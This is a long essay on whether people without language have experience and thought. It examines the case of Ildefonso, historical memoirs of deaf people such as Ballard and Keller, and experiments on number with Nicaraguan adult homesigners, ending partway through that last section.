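In *The Philosophical Baby* (2009), the psychologist Alison Gopnik compares adult attention to a spotlight, which makes one thing vivid and leaves the rest in the dark, and a baby's attention to a lantern, which lights up everything around it. She suggests that adults come closest to a baby's experience in a foreign city, where everything is new and they have not yet learned what to ignore. She also suggests that babies may in some ways be more conscious than adults.

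Her argument starts from the brain. When an adult attends to something, some chemicals make nerve cells in the relevant areas more responsive, while others quieten the rest. Babies have plenty of the chemicals that increase responsiveness, but their systems for suppressing distraction are immature. They are also bad at ignoring things. If attention makes experience vivid, and babies attend to almost everything, then almost everything should be vivid to them.

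Babies who cannot ignore distractions may not be aware of many things at once. They might instead jump from one thing to the next and take in little of each, as the long attentional blink in infants suggests. The clearest support for a broad form of attention comes from children who can already talk. In 2017, Daniel Plebanek and Vladimir Sloutsky asked four- and five-year-olds and adults to attend to one of two overlapping shapes. The adults were better at noticing changes in that shape, but the children were better at noticing changes in the shape they were supposed to ignore.

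## Who was Ildefonso, and what does his case establish?

Ildefonso is the pseudonym of a man from Mexico who was 27 and had no language when Susan Schaller began teaching him American Sign Language in Los Angeles in the 1970s. She told his story in *A Man Without Words* (1991), which has a foreword by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. Nobody can describe what it was like to be a baby, but a person who learns a first language as an adult might remember the years before it.

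Almost everything outsiders know about Ildefonso comes from Schaller's book or from interviews she gave decades after the lessons. He appears in a short documentary, KarmaTube's *A Man Without Words*, but Schaller tells the story there too.

### A man in a reading class

Schaller described her first meeting with Ildefonso in a 2009 interview with the magazine Works & Conversations. A community college had put about 20 deaf people into a class called Reading Skills, though only about three of them mainly needed help with reading. Ildefonso stood in a corner with his arms wrapped around himself, looking frightened but watching everyone's mouths. An aide opened a workbook, took his hand and made him draw a line from a picture of a cat to the letters C-A-T. He looked blank, and the aide moved on.

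Schaller went up to him and signed "Hello, my name is Susan", and he signed back a rough copy. In Radiolab's *Words that Change the World* (2010), she recalls that when she tried to correct him, he copied the correction too. She thought a man who knew Mexican Sign Language would have answered in it, and she gradually concluded that he knew no language at all. The instructor told her that an uncle brought him every day and that the staff did not know what to do with him.

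Accounts of Schaller's meeting with Ildefonso conflict. Schaller says she was 17 in 1972 and 22 when they met, which would put the meeting in about 1977. Awakin's *Deep Listening* (2012), a set of notes from a call with her, also gives her age as 22. UC Press' *A Man Without Words*, her publisher's description of the book, describes her as a 24-year-old graduate student, which would move the meeting to about 1979. Some summaries of the book say she moved to Los Angeles in 1970, when she would have been about 15. The Los Angeles Times' *A Man Without Words* (1995), a brief notice of a later edition, places the meeting in a school for the deaf. These conflicts are a reason not to rely on the exact details of any one retelling, but they don't change what the case implies about language.

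### From copying to naming

For weeks Ildefonso copied whatever Schaller signed and looked as if he were asking whether he was doing it right. At other times he treated her signs as orders. The sign for "book" looks like someone opening a book, so when she made it, he opened one. When she signed "stand", he stood up.

These mistakes show that Ildefonso already knew that people can use gestures to get a message across. He recognised an action in the movement of Schaller's hands and guessed that she wanted him to perform it. He seems to have missed that a person can also use a gesture just to name or mention something.

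*From Languageless Interaction to Enlanguaged Interaction* (1999), the philosopher Anne Mackenzie's doctoral thesis on the case, describes early lessons that begin with a tree and move on to a cat. Schaller tried a picture of a cat with a sign, then the written word with a sign, and then a mime. When these failed, she stopped teaching Ildefonso and acted out a lesson for someone else.

Schaller put out an empty chair and taught an imaginary student, without looking at Ildefonso. She mimed picking up a cat and stroking it, made the sign for "cat", which represents whiskers, and wrote C-A-T on the board. Then she changed chairs and became the student, who at first misunderstood and stroked the letters as if they were the animal. Playing the teacher again, she shook her head. She also mimed taking an idea out of her head and throwing it to the student, who caught it and put it into their own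 head.

The anthropologist Greg Downey points out in Neuroanthropology's *Life without language* that to follow this last mime, Ildefonso had to understand that people have ideas, that ideas are in their heads, and that an idea can pass from one head to another like a ball. That is a figure of speech, and an odd one for somebody who has never heard it. Ildefonso's slowness may therefore reflect the difficulty of the lessons as much as any limit on his thinking.

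Schaller repeated the performance for days. Ildefonso stopped copying her and watched, and often looked bored. When she had almost given up, she saw him sit up rigid with his hands flat on the table and his eyes wide. He looked around the room and began pointing at things, and she made the sign for each one. Soon he put his head in his arms and sobbed so hard that the table shook.

The objects Ildefonso points to vary between accounts. Schaller mentioned the table and the window to Works & Conversations, and the table, the door, the clock and herself to Radiolab. In a blogger's review of the book, Grab the Lapels' *A Man Without Words* (2021), Ildefonso asks about a book and then the door. These could all be examples from a longer list, and the main events are the same in each account.

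Schaller summarises what he had understood as "Everything has a name!" Those are her words, because Ildefonso had no way to express them. His pointing fits her interpretation, but it would also fit a smaller discovery, that her signs were not orders and that she would give him one for anything he pointed at. Schaller says she can only guess why he wept, and her guess is that he saw what he had missed for 27 years.

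### Four months of lessons

Ildefonso kept a list of words on a piece of paper. He folded and unfolded it as if it were treasure, and added to it every day. According to Grab the Lapels, he often ignored the lessons Schaller had planned and led her to whatever he wanted to know about. But his progress was slow. Schaller consulted Ursula Bellugi, a leading researcher on sign language, who doubted that a man of his age could learn a first language and found no documented case of it. After about four months, Ildefonso told Schaller that he had to leave the class to work.

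Ildefonso had little trouble with simple arithmetic. He started with the numbers one to nine and later moved on to larger ones. He had already handled money in shops, so the numerals may have given him a way to write down something he could partly do. But nobody had tested him before the lessons, and he may have first learned exact numbers in that classroom.

Proper names were harder for Ildefonso, who did not know his own name when Schaller met him. He could use the sign for "door" with any door, whereas a personal name picks out one individual and often has no other meaning. A man who communicates by pointing and miming can point at his uncle or imitate him, so he may not see the use of a name until he wants to mention his uncle to someone who has never met him.

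Time was the hardest subject. Ildefonso had seen people celebrate birthdays all his life without knowing what they were for. Schaller managed to explain that he had one too, and that they could count the days until it came. As his twenty-eighth birthday approached, he became nervous that other people would forget it. This shows that he could by then look forward to a particular day and worry about what others would remember, but he had been learning signs for months, so it does not show whether he could have done so before.

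Schaller later tried to see him about once a year and liked to ask when they had last met. He preferred to answer with a season or a holiday, such as "the Christmas time". He can use dates but thinks it strange to count time that way. He also gets lost when a sentence refers to too many different times.

Schaller says this is not a cognitive problem, because Ildefonso had followed the sun, the cows and the rains for 27 years. Neuroanthropology adds that societies differ in how they think about time and how closely they follow the clock. This reasonably explains his dislike of dates, which are a convention that somebody has to teach. It is less convincing as an explanation for his trouble with complicated sentences, which might come from learning his first language so late. Neither difficulty suggests that he had lived only in the present, since he followed the seasons and so knew that the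 rains would return.

### The men in green

When they reached the colours, green upset Ildefonso. Schaller learned why months later, when he had enough language to tell her about some of his past. United States Border Patrol agents, who wear green uniforms, had caught him and sent him back to Mexico, and he had no idea why. Schaller asked at the local office how agents dealt with people who had no language, and they told her that they met such people all the time.

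Ildefonso's account of his arrests is stronger evidence of memory than his reaction to the colour, because an animal can learn to fear a colour that went with something bad without recalling any particular occasion. The arrests happened before he knew any signs, and he could still describe them once he had learned some, so he must have stored the events without words and put them into words afterwards.

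The children who had played with the toy-shrinking machine did not do this. Ildefonso's case suggests that lacking words at the time is not why such memories are hard to describe later. But he was probably an adult or nearly one when agents caught him, and his brain was far more mature than a two-year-old's. Schaller also helped him tell the story, and she might have filled in gaps without noticing.

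### A brother and a room of friends

Schaller lost touch with Ildefonso for four or five years, then looked for him because she had decided to write the book. In Radiolab's *New Words, New World* (2010), she describes meeting him in a restaurant with his brother Mario, whom she had never met. Mario was also deaf and had no language. When she expressed her amazement, Ildefonso offered to introduce her to some friends.

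Ildefonso took Schaller to a small apartment where six deaf Mexican men were acting out a bullfight. She says none of them had a language. One man played the bull, then the matador, then somebody in the crowd, and added a detail such as a hat. Another man got up, repeated the scene and added something else, perhaps a person with glasses. Schaller thought they were taking 45 minutes to ask each other whether they remembered a woman at a bullfight they had attended.

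Schaller may have been right that the men were remembering a real event, but she couldn't check, and they might have been making up the story as they went along. Either way, they were thinking about things that were not in the room and following a scene from several people's positions. Each man also had to keep track of what the others had added.

The visit is hard to reconcile with the publisher's claim that Ildefonso had lived in "total isolation". He had a brother he could communicate with, friends who shared his situation and an uncle who took him to class. But he had no one who could explain things to him, such as why men in green had taken him away.

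### What Schaller saw and what she inferred

Ildefonso had supported himself for years before he learned to sign. Schaller guesses that he was herding sheep and goats and begging at about six or seven. Later he made his way to the United States, found food and somewhere to live, and communicated with other deaf people. Schaller witnessed almost none of this, but learned some of it from him afterwards and inferred the rest.

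Her account often moves from what he did to what he must have been thinking. The table separates the two.

| What Schaller saw | What she inferred |
|---|---|
| He studied people's mouths. | He thought that others understood one another by sight, and that he was stupid because he could not. |
| He copied her signs or obeyed them. | He did not know that people take turns in a conversation. |
| He sat up, pointed at objects and wept. | He had realised that everything has a name, and was grieving for what he had missed. |
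| The colour green upset him. | It reminded him of the border patrol. |
| His friends acted out a bullfight in turns. | They had no language, and were recalling something that had happened to them. |

Ildefonso's later accounts support some of these inferences. He told her about the men in green, and he has often described his earlier self as stupid. Other inferences rest on her reading of his face.

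Schaller's inference that Ildefonso survived by copying is one of the less certain ones. In her example of tomato picking, he could see that people who filled a bucket received green paper, which they could exchange for tortillas at a shop. By doing the same, he could eat without knowing what money was. But a man who works for paper because he can later exchange it for food understands a good deal about money, even if he knows nothing about banks or prices. Neuroanthropology also doubts that imitation can explain everything he did, because people often face problems when there is nobody to imitate. Schaller herself told Awakin that he had to make up his own explanations for everything, which is more than copying.

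### "I think differently now"

Schaller has asked Ildefonso many times what it was like to have no language, but he does not want to talk about it. He calls it the dark time. He lets his lower lip drop and moves his hands aimlessly, to show a man who does not know what is going on. She tells him he was not stupid and only lacked a language, but he returns to the same answer. He would rather talk about learning to sign, when everything "became light" and he discovered he could ask questions and get answers.

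Ildefonso describes feeling bewildered and ashamed during the years he calls "dark." Those are unpleasant experiences, so he is not describing a life without experience. He may have learned to think of those years as dark only after he had something to compare them with.

His most specific remark came a couple of years after the visit to his friends. Schaller asked about them, and he said he could no longer talk to them. When she pressed him about his earlier life, he said, "I don't know, I don't remember. I think differently now." Downey suspects that learning a language may have weakened or displaced some other way of thinking and communicating.

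That is possible, but the remark is weak evidence for it. Schaller also says that Ildefonso was no longer willing to do all the miming, which sounds more like impatience than inability. He may have lost interest in miming once he could say in a few seconds what used to take 45 minutes.

It's also harder to remember how you used to think than what happened. Few people could say how they did sums before they learned their multiplication tables, though they may remember the classroom. People even disagree about how they think now. Several readers of Downey's essay wrote that they hardly ever think in words and found it strange that anyone does. Ildefonso might remember the men in green clearly and still be unable to describe how he thought at the time.

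Ildefonso's own testimony also comes through Schaller. He gives it in a language he learned late, to the person who first taught him, and the public mostly reads her English version. This doesn't make it false, but it does mean that a single sentence such as "I think differently now" cannot support a detailed theory of thought without language.

### Was he really without a language?

Carol Padden, a deaf scholar of sign languages, reviewed the book in the *American Journal of Psychology* in 1992. She suggested that Ildefonso probably already had some competence with symbols, and that Schaller was teaching him a new set of symbols to attach to it. She also objected to Schaller comparing him with Victor and Genie, because he had grown up with people who cared for him and could get along socially in ways the other two could not. Schaller does acknowledge in the book that living without language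 is not the same as living in the woods or being tied to a chair.

Padden had not examined Ildefonso, so her suggestion about symbols was a conjecture, but much of Schaller's own evidence supports it. Ildefonso interpreted gestures as requests from the first days, and he communicated with Mario and his friends. Another reviewer noticed that when Ildefonso met a deaf person in the book, the two exchanged more in a short conversation than Schaller had managed with him in weeks. He may have been a homesigner, and two deaf brothers could have developed their homesign further than a deaf child alone among hearing relatives.

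The bullfight is some evidence against crediting Ildefonso with a full language. If the men had shared a sign for "remember" and a way to describe an absent woman, they would not have needed to act out the whole scene repeatedly. But they had more than pure mime, since Mackenzie finds both standard signs and signs they had invented in their exchanges. She calls Ildefonso a "probable case" of a person without language, and discusses whether such a person might lack it only in the sense that a functionally blind person lacks sight. A functionally blind person may still see a little, but not enough to rely on. Similarly, Ildefonso may have had pieces of a language without being able to use them with most people.

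The linguist Jürgen Tesak, also writing in 1992, made the more damaging criticism in the journal *Language* that Schaller gives no systematic data on what Ildefonso could say or understand at any stage, and that her information about his background is contradictory. Tesak thought her claims about Ildefonso's mind before language had no sound empirical basis, and advised readers to treat the book with "a maximum of caution".

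Schaller never presented her account as research. She writes on the first page that she is neither deaf nor a linguist, and she told Works & Conversations that she wrote for ordinary readers because academics would have dismissed any pretence of expertise. This is a fair answer to the charge of bad science, but the data are still missing. A few simple tests before the lessons, such as asking Ildefonso to match sets of objects or describe a picture to Mario, would have settled questions that nobody can answer now.

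Tesak's criticism applies to some of the book's claims more than others. Schaller could see without a controlled test that Ildefonso could not answer her in any sign language and that he later learned to, but she would have needed one to establish that he had no concept of a name. His case is not unique. In a comment on Downey's essay, Sanjay Gulati, a deaf psychiatrist, wrote that he had many patients without any language. He said they had great difficulty thinking and understanding other people's feelings, whereas Schaller emphasises Ildefonso's intelligence. Psychiatric patients are likely to have more problems than most people without language, so neither description is necessarily typical.

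### Learning to converse

Mackenzie accepts Schaller's account as her main evidence but disagrees with the usual interpretation. In her view, the early lessons failed because they treated language as a set of symbols for passing on information. Ildefonso began to make progress when Schaller stopped showing him signs and tried to confer with him, so that each responded to what the other had just said. Mackenzie follows this change through three of their conversations and argues that vocabulary and grammar were secondary to it. She draws on the biologist Humberto Maturana, who explained language as a product of how living things interact.

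She calls what the friends did "performer-audience interaction", in which one person performs and the others watch. On this reading, Ildefonso took Schaller to the apartment to answer her question about his earlier thinking, by showing her how people interact without language. He had already tried twice to answer her directly.

Mackenzie's account fits several of the facts. Ildefonso treated signs as things to copy or obey, as someone might who had never taken part in a question-and-answer conversation. The account also explains why he did not become fluent as soon as he discovered names, and why he values being able to ask questions above everything else he gained.

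It is less convincing as a reason to treat words as secondary. Ildefonso demanded signs immediately after the discovery, and he could hardly have asked about the past or an absent person without them. His friends were also more than an audience, since each of them took up the story and changed it. In Schaller's account on Radiolab, he offered the visit because she was so surprised by Mario, so it is less clear that he meant it as an answer. Learning to converse and learning words probably helped each other, and we cannot separate their effects using one teacher's account.

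### Experience, memory and thought

The case gives good reason to believe that Ildefonso was conscious before he learned to sign, though it adds little to what most people would assume about any healthy adult. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* remarks in a note that he "certainly seems to have been conscious". He looked afraid, kept coming back to lessons that bored and frustrated him, and worked for food he would get later. Nobody could dismiss this behaviour as reflex, as a sceptic might dismiss a newborn's grimace. He later described those years as a bad time, which also implies that he remembers feeling something during them.

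There is also some evidence that Ildefonso was conscious of himself. If he really thought at the time that he was stupid, he must have compared himself with other people and judged himself worse. He said he thought this only in retrospect, but his habit of studying mouths makes it plausible. He seems to have known that others were doing something he could not, and to have kept trying to work out what it was.

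His account of the men in green is the book's most useful evidence about memory. It indicates that an adult can remember events from a time when he knew no conventional language, and can describe them after learning one. If he already had a fairly rich homesign, he might have discussed the arrests with Mario, which would make the account weaker evidence of memory without language. Nobody recorded what the brothers could tell each other.

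The evidence for thought without language is strong for practical reasoning and weak for anything more abstract. The psychologist Steven Pinker has cited languageless people who rebuild broken locks. *Pinker on the thinker* replies that they might do it with visual imagery alone, and that nobody credits a spider with a language of thought because it builds a web. The comparison is weak because a spider builds the web typical of its species, while a person who mends an unfamiliar lock has to find out what is wrong with it. Picturing how the parts fit and working out which one has failed is thinking, even if it happens entirely in images. The reply is right that mending locks does not establish a capacity for abstract thought of the kind a scientist uses.

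Ildefonso's difficulties may reflect a lack of information as much as a lack of words. Downey notes that he understood macho behaviour, since he could see it, but not history or why the border patrol had sent him away. He could see the border agents too, but not the border itself, which exists because governments agree on it and people tell each other about it. An intelligent person who had never heard of countries would be just as puzzled, whatever language they spoke. Much of what Ildefonso gained when he learned to sign may therefore have been answers to questions he could already wonder about.

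## What have others reported about their lives before language?

Ildefonso does not like to talk about the years before he could sign, but several other people have written about theirs. They all learned a language as children or young teenagers, so they describe a child's mind rather than a languageless adult's. Even before that, each had some way of communicating with their family.

| Person | Hearing and sight | Age when lessons in a language began | Communication before that |
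|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Massieu, French teacher | Deaf from birth | 13 | Signs shared with five deaf brothers and sisters |
| Melville Ballard, American teacher | Deaf from infancy | Nearly 11 | Gesture and mime with parents and brothers |
| Theophilus d'Estrella, American teacher and artist | Deaf from birth | 8 or 9 | Gestures of his own and of people around him |
| Helen Keller, American writer | Deaf and blind from 19 months | 6 | A little speech before her illness, then homesign |
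| Don Fulk, American memoirist | Deaf from age 3 | 10 (sign language from 12) | Speech until age 3, then gesture |
| Emmanuelle Laborit, French actress | Deaf from birth | 7 (sign language) | Gesture and sounds |

### Massieu's family signs

Massieu grew up in a poor family near Bordeaux. At 13 years and nine months he entered a school run by the Abbé Sicard, a priest who became famous for teaching deaf children, and he later taught in Paris. Laurent Clerc's *Jean Massieu* (1849) reprinted an English translation of Massieu's written account of his childhood. Clerc was also deaf, and Massieu had been his first teacher.

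The household had six deaf children, so the family's signs were probably unusually rich. Massieu says the neighbours understood the signs but strangers never did. He also says he knew numbers before he had any lessons. He counted on his fingers, and past ten he cut notches in a stick.

His strongest memories are of wanting to read. He envied the children who went to school, and cried when his father told him by signs that a deaf boy could never learn. He put his fingers in his ears and demanded a cure. Then he went to the school without telling his parents and asked the master by signs to teach him, but the master pushed him out.

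Massieu's father made him kneel and pray every morning and evening, so he moved his lips as he had seen others do. He told an interviewer that he had been thinking of the sky. He wanted it to come down at night to cure the sick and make his vegetables grow, and he hid in ditches to watch it happen. When hail damaged the plants or his parents stayed ill, he made threatening signs at the sky.

### Ballard's question and d'Estrella's moon

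Many educated people in the nineteenth century doubted that a deaf child without lessons could think about general ideas. The essay *On Thought without Words, and the Relation of Words to Thought* describes a deaf person as someone who "sees everything, but understands nothing", and whose home-made signs are too simple for abstract ideas.

In 1881, Samuel Porter, who taught at the National College for deaf students in Washington, published a reply titled "Is Thought Possible Without Language?" His main witness was Ballard, an instructor at the college. Ballard's father used to take him on business rides to make up for what his brothers could learn by ear. On those rides, when he was eight or nine and still two or three years from starting school, Ballard began to ask himself how the world had come into being.

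Ballard recalls that he had understood since he was about five that children come from parents and that animals reproduce. He also knew that plants grow from earlier plants, so he wanted to know where the first man, animal and plant had come from. Passing a huge old stump one day, he wondered whether the first man might have risen out of it. He rejected the idea as absurd, because the stump was only what remained of a tree, and the tree must have started small like the saplings nearby. Eventually the problem frightened him and he put it aside, but he kept returning to it until he went to school.

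The philosopher and psychologist William James quoted Ballard at length in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). James thought that people who reach the same conclusion through English words, German words, pictures or remembered touches have had substantially the same thought. He took Ballard's memories as proof that a deaf person can reason with images as well as others do with words.

In 1892, James published the recollections of a second witness, d'Estrella, as "Thought Before Language". The New York Public Library's *Theophilus Hope D'Estralla* gives his year of birth as 1851, and a library record, *d'Estrella, Theophilus Hope*, lists him as the first pupil of the California School for the Deaf, in May 1860. He told James that he had thought in pictures and signs before he went there. He noticed that the moon seemed to follow him and tested whether it did. He imagined that a strong man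 behind the hills tossed the sun up and caught it again. He also stole small coins without much worry until he took a gold one by mistake, which troubled him. James argued that d'Estrella could hardly have had gestures for the logical steps in his reasoning about the moon, and so must have taken those steps without gestures.

### Keller's "no-world"

In *The World I Live In* (1908), Helen Keller writes that before her teacher came she lived in "a world that was a no-world" and did not know that she existed. She felt anger, satisfaction and desire, but says she had neither will nor intellect. She ran to shut the window when she smelled rain, and attributes this to the kind of association that makes animals take shelter. She says she began to think only when she learned the meaning of "I" and "me": "Then consciousness first existed for me."

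Helen Keller's case is a poor test of life without any language. According to The New York Review of Books, she was just beginning to talk when illness left her deaf and blind at 19 months, and her teacher arrived about five years later. *The Genesis of Ideas In the Blind Deaf Mute* (1883) found no authentic case of a person born both deaf and blind who had become highly educated, and concluded that unconscious memories of the first two years matter enormously. It based this conclusion on a handful of life stories, some about people who had been badly neglected. But it is reasonable to think that Keller benefited from having seen, heard and started to speak.

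She also had many home-made signs. To ask her mother for ice cream, she imitated turning the handle of the freezer. As she did this, she could taste the ice cream and feel the handle in her hand, and she says she "thought" and desired in her fingers. A child who can imagine a food that is not there, and ask for it with a sign her mother understands, has more of a mind than "no-world" suggests.

Keller's earlier autobiography, *The Story of My Life* (1903), is hard to reconcile with the later book. In it she writes that before her teacher came, she already knew she was different from other people, and had noticed that they used their mouths where she used signs. She would stand between two people who were talking, touch their lips, move her own without result, and kick and scream in frustration. After hurting her nurse in a temper, she felt something like regret. If those memories are right,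 she compared herself with others and found that she lacked something, which requires at least a simple form of self-consciousness.

### How far the accounts conflict

Some of the disagreement between Keller and the others is about words. By "consciousness" she means knowing that she existed and being able to reflect on it, and by "thought" she means something more than association. Her claim that consciousness began with "I" is therefore about self-consciousness. She calls her earlier sensations extremely acute, and remembers dreaming about bananas so vividly that in the morning she went to the sideboard to look for them.

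The rest of the disagreement may come from real differences between the children. Ballard could watch the countryside from his father's carriage, while Keller knew only what she could touch, smell or taste. She was also younger, since her lessons began at six and Ballard dates his great question to eight or nine. Nobody can say whether Keller would have wondered about the first man if her teacher had arrived three years later.

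Ballard reports remembering a thought, whereas Keller mostly fails to remember having any and infers that she had none. Part of her evidence is that she has no bodily memory of ever wrinkling her forehead in thought, but people can easily forget doing this or never do it. She admits that she can only know what her years before language were like from the testimony of her parents and friends.

In her memoir *The Cry of the Gull*, Laborit remembers her first seven years as unconnected images. She believes she had no sense of time passing, and when her mother mentioned yesterday or tomorrow, the words meant nothing to her. But many hearing adults also remember their early childhood as a few disconnected scenes, so the gaps may reflect her memory more than how she experienced time then.

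In *An Invincible Spirit*, Don Fulk recalls an evening when he wanted to tell two neighbours that he would like to play again the next day. He was about ten and had just started school. He drew the sun in the dirt, moved his hand down to show it setting, mimed going to sleep and waking up, and then ran as if to play. The boys stared at him and left. He had an idea of tomorrow and a plan for it, whether or not he had a word for it. Fulk had heard and presumably spoken English until he was three, which may have helped.

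### Wittgenstein's question

In section 342 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asks whether Ballard can be sure that he has correctly translated his wordless thought into words. He is not willing to say that Ballard's memory deceives him, but he finds such recollections strange and does not know what one can conclude from them about the person's past.

Ballard cannot check his words against the original thought, as someone could check a translation against a Spanish letter. He has only his present conviction that he was thinking "How came the world into being?" As an eight-year-old looking at hills from a carriage, he might have felt a vague wonder at how much there was of everything, or wondered who looked after it all. Years later, after he had met the question of the world's origin at school and in church, he could have remembered either as that question.

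Ballard has a partial defence. People can often tell what a thought was about from what it led to, and his led him to consider the stump and find a good reason for rejecting it. A vague sense of wonder would not have done that. If he really reasoned this way, "Where did the first man come from?" is a fair description of what he was asking, even if no sentence went through his mind. But his reasoning about the stump comes from the same memory, recalled in the same adult English, so Wittgenstein could ask his question about that too.

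Actions that other people saw would be better evidence. When Ballard's mother pointed at the sky and solemnly told him about a being who lived there, he kept asking her whether it was the sun, the moon or a star. She also told him later that he had once asked her about a dead uncle, who looked asleep to him. These exchanges suggest that he was curious about more than his meals and games, but they too come only from Ballard's own account.

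James had less excuse for overlooking the problem, because he describes it in the same chapter. He writes that memory rarely reproduces a past thought accurately, and that the best method is to repeat the sentence that expressed it. He concedes that introspection is inadequate for a thought that was never put into a sentence. It is hard to see why Ballard, recalling his thoughts thirty years later, should be an exception.

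### What teachers and churches may have added

Ordinary childhood memories can be wrong even when no translation is involved. In a study published in 1995, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell had 24 adults read an invented account, supposedly supplied by a relative, of being lost in a shopping centre as a child. About a quarter came to remember the event, at least in part. Infantile amnesia is a smaller concern for memories of life before language, because most of them come from ages that hearing adults also remember, though it may explain some of the gaps in Keller's account.

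Keller had particular reason to be careful. At eleven she wrote a story called "The Frost King", which turned out to follow a published story that someone had read to her years before. She did not remember hearing it and believed that she had made up her own. She admitted afterwards that she could not always tell her own ideas from those she had read. In 1908 she attributed her awakening to the opening of "two faculties", freedom and rationality. This explanation also seems to owe something to her reading, since the Christian mystic Emanuel Swedenborg, whom she followed devotedly, considered these two faculties essential to being human.

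Massieu's memories may have been shaped by his teacher, Sicard. Book Excerptise, a set of extracts from Oliver Sacks's *Seeing Voices*, quotes Sicard's opinion that a deaf person "has no symbols for fixing and combining ideas". Massieu, whom Sicard exhibited to the public as proof of his method, likewise wrote that his mind had been "very poor" and would never have grown without Sicard. Yet he also described keeping count with notches as a boy, working out that moving lips carried information because his father threatened him after people had talked, and planning a secret trip to school. These details are more convincing than his judgment of his own mind because they go against what Sicard believed.

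The people who collected these stories often wanted to know whether deaf people had an idea of God before they learned language. Harvey Peet, who ran the New York school for the deaf, traced the public's curiosity to a feeling that children cut off from conversation must have an instinctive language and inborn ideas of religion. In *Notions Of The Deaf And Dumb Before Instruction* (1855), he rejected the claim that God had secretly revealed himself to deaf people who seemed to enjoy worship, since they might only be imitating those around them. Massieu's father had taught him to kneel and had shown him a church statue of an old man with a long beard, whom Massieu then imagined living beyond the sun. Yet Massieu's interviewer, less cautious than Peet, called his prayers to the sky "a new proof of innate religion".

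Ballard's mother had also told him about the being in the sky, so he did not think up his whole cosmology alone. Homesign in general lets children share ideas with others. For example, a child can ask his brother by gesture where thunder comes from and get a zigzag of the finger in reply. Ballard and Massieu therefore recall thinking without a conventional language, but they still had symbols. James argued that d'Estrella had no gestures for his logical steps, but this was an assumption, because nobody had recorded the signs.

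### Remembering a feeling and remembering a thought

The accounts are much better evidence that these children had experiences than of what they thought. If Ballard correctly remembers anything about what the rides were like for him, such as his delight in the scenery, then he had experiences, even if he is wrong about the year, the stump and the question. But to report accurately what he thought, he has to have remembered the exact content of a thought for decades and then found the right words for it. "How came the world into being?" and "Who looks after all this?" are different thoughts, and a small error in memory or wording would turn one into the other.

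The witnesses also agree far more about experience than about thought. Keller denies having had ideas but remembers anger and the taste of ice cream. Massieu remembers envy and grief, and Fulk remembers sitting through Thanksgiving dinners, frightened and lonely, while everyone's mouths moved. They lived in different times, had different teachers and held different theories about their own minds, so a shared religious or educational tradition is unlikely to have produced all of these memories. The feelings they report also fit what they did at the time, such as crying, screaming or running away to school, and that behavior did not depend on finding the right words later.

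The agreement among these six accounts is weaker evidence about deaf children in general. All six people became fluent enough to publish their accounts or to interest someone who published them, and four were teachers or professional writers. Children who wondered less, or who never learned enough language to describe their early years, have left no accounts.

Memory also cannot prove that there was experience, because the brain can store information without awareness. A sceptic might suggest that Keller's brain stored information this way until she was six, and that she turned the stored traces into a remembered taste only after she had words. But someone could raise the same doubt about a hearing adult's memory of yesterday's lunch, and it is no more persuasive in Keller's case unless there is an independent reason to think that experience needs language.

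## What can adults without a conventional language do in controlled tests?

Although nobody can check what Ballard was thinking in his father's carriage, researchers can give the same puzzle to adults who have no conventional language now and to neighbours who do, and compare their answers. The fullest experiments of this kind took place in Nicaragua with four deaf homesigners.

### The homesigners and their gestures

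In *Number without a language model* (2011), Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues worked with three men and a woman, aged 20 to 29, who did not know one another. They were too deaf to learn Spanish, had never learned Nicaraguan Sign Language and had not gone to school regularly. All four had paid jobs and spent time with hearing friends and relatives. They could mentally rotate objects as well as their hearing siblings and friends could, and they had not been born with an intellectual disability.

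Gagne and Coppola also tested three men and a woman, aged 26 to 35. They may well have been the same people, a few years older. If so, most of the evidence about adult homesigners' thinking comes from four people.

Each homesigner had developed a separate gesture system. In *Communicating about quantity without a language model* (2013), Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow had them watch short cartoons and describe each one to a hearing friend or relative who could not see the screen. One man described four sheep leaving a pen by making his gesture for "go" with four fingers extended, so a single gesture gave both the action and the number. The homesigners could also indicate "more than one" without giving a number, as English speakers do by adding *-s* to a noun.

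The hearing friends and relatives had gestured with the homesigners for at least twelve years, but their gestures followed only some of these patterns. The researchers also studied a seven-year-old homesigner, whose gestures had all the properties they had found in the adult homesigners' gestures, while his mother's did not. The homesigners therefore probably did not copy the patterns from hearing people, though they may well have learned from them to hold up fingers for a number.

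### Is homesign a language?

The case for calling homesign a language is based on its structure. Coppola and colleagues list features found in various homesign systems, including nouns and verbs, grammatical subjects, and ways to ask a question or deny something. Some of these findings come from children, so they may not all apply to the four adults.

The main argument against counting homesign as a language is that so few people share it. Even a homesigner's relatives do not fully understand it. Carrigan and Coppola (2017) found that mothers understood their deaf adult child's homesign descriptions of simple events less well than a hearing child's descriptions in Spanish. Gagne and Coppola say that homesign is "not a fully developed language", although it has many of a language's properties.

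The philosopher Endre Begby is more sceptical about the grammar of homesign. In *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects* (2023), he describes its structure as minimal and says that homesigners have virtually no public vocabulary. But he considers them skilled communicators. They make sure the other person is looking before they gesture, watch for signs of understanding, and change the gesture and try again if they see none.

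The history of Nicaraguan Sign Language suggests that homesigners mainly lack other people to sign with. According to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*, the first cohort of signers began as homesigners. A school in Managua had 25 deaf pupils in 1974 and 251 in 1983, and once these children had one another to sign with, they began to create a language.

Whether people call homesign a language depends largely on whether they care more about its structure or about its being shared. For interpreting the experiments, the label matters less than what the four adults had to work with. They had no list of numbers to count with and no vocabulary shared with other people, but they did have symbols, so their successes do not show that a person could do the same without any.

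### Counting without number words

The Pirahã and the Mundurukú, two peoples of the Brazilian Amazon, have trouble matching large sets exactly. The Mundurukú have no words for exact numbers above five, and the Pirahã may have no exact number words. Their difficulty might come from lacking the words or from a way of life in which exact large numbers rarely matter. To separate these explanations, Spaepen and colleagues tested homesigners in Nicaragua, where people use exact numbers all the time.

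The homesigners could handle money. They could show by gesture that a note was worth 500, and pick the more valuable of two notes. Three of the four did better than chance on every money test, including comparisons such as nine 10-unit coins against a 100-unit note.

The homesigners were less exact when they described the cartoons. They held up more fingers when there were more objects, but the number was often slightly wrong. One homesigner held up nine fingers for ten sheep. The exact number may not have seemed important to the story, so the researchers also set tasks that required it.

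In one task, an experimenter showed homesigners cards with up to 30 items and asked how many there were. She helped them correct their mistakes so that they would know she wanted an exact number. The researchers scored only the first answer to each card and analysed only the cards with up to 20 items. The homesigners were always right for one, two and three items. For larger sets they were right only 44 per cent of the time, although they usually came close.

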